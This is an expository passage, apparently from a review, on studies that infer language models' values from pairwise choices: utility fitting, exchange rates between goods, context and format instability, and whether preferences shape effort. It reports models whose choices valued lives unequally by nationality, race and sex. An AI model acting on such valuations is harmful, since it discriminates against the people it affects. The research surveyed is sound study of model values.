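Researchers have also used choices to study what language models themselves seem to value. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as a fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak, and fitted Thurstone's model to the choices. The largest models' preferences formed cycles less than 1 percent of the time.

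To get exchange rates, they varied the quantities and fitted a curve for each good:

utility of N units = a × ln N + b.

If two goods have the same a, equally good quantities of them differ by a factor of exp((difference in b) ÷ a). With a at 1, a difference of 2.3 in b means that one unit of one good is worth about ten of the other. This is a better way to get ratios than comparing Bradley-Terry strengths, because the unknown amount of noise cancels out. Doubling all the utilities doubles both a and b, which leaves the exchange rate unchanged.

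The choices of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. In October 2025, Arctotherium used a similar method on newer models in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* and found only one, Grok 4 Fast, that was approximately egalitarian across race and sex.

But GPT-4o had to pick one of the two options. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) let it answer "No preference", and it did so for every pair of countries. Without that option, it again favored some countries. The neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o has no such preferences, since a model might deny them when asked directly, as Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated. But the results show that the format of the question can determine whether there is any preference to measure. The wording may matter too, because the original question asks which "state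 of the world" the model prefers without stating that the people in the other option die.

### Similar orders, unstable rates

Mazeika and colleagues used correlations to check that the utilities stayed similar when they translated or rephrased the questions, but correlations can be high even when the exchange rates change a lot. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make such choices in five contexts, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The models' rankings of 50 outcomes had an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts.

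They then calculated ratios of utility, counting "no change" as zero. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio in the highest context was 2.47 times the ratio in the lowest. Comparing these extremes exaggerates the usual change, since the typical shift between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. Some of this is probably sampling noise. For a tenth of pairs, though, the ratio changed by a factor of at least 22, perhaps because ratios become unstable when an outcome has a utility near zero. Similarly, Sempere's researchers mostly agreed on the order of documents but not on the ratios.

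Stated amounts are also unstable, which matters if companies want AI systems to supply strengths of preference in place of human labelers. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) described a user's preferences to six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They asked for the most the user would pay for a single item and for the change in price that would make the user indifferent between two items. A user who would pay at most $400 for one flight and $340 for another should be indifferent between them when the first costs $60 more.

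None of the six models gave mutually consistent answers. Even with the best-fitting value for each item, the typical error was 2 to 6 percent of the price for flights and apartments and 19 to 45 percent for hotels. In 2 to 13 percent of comparisons, a model's answers to the two kinds of question clearly favored different items. There was no human comparison group, so it's unclear whether people would be more consistent. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), changing the language of the prompt changed the payment models accepted for a user's inconvenience by up to a factor of 100.

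Choices may sometimes reveal a model's values despite these inconsistencies. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) trained a model to have a known attitude to risk, then estimated that attitude from the model's choices. It recovered both levels it tried with high precision. This is one of the few tests of accuracy for any of these methods, but the researchers had deliberately made the preference consistent.

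Consistent choices may also be a poor guide to what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities that predicted 94 percent of seven models' held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, translations and other texts for a competition in which the winner's sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked high or low. Judges preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better text 76.8 percent of the time, so the models were able to improve. The experiment didn't test whether preferences affect what models choose to do, only whether they affect how well models do it. In open-ended questions about what to choose, Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models picked their highest-utility option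 more than 60 percent of the time.
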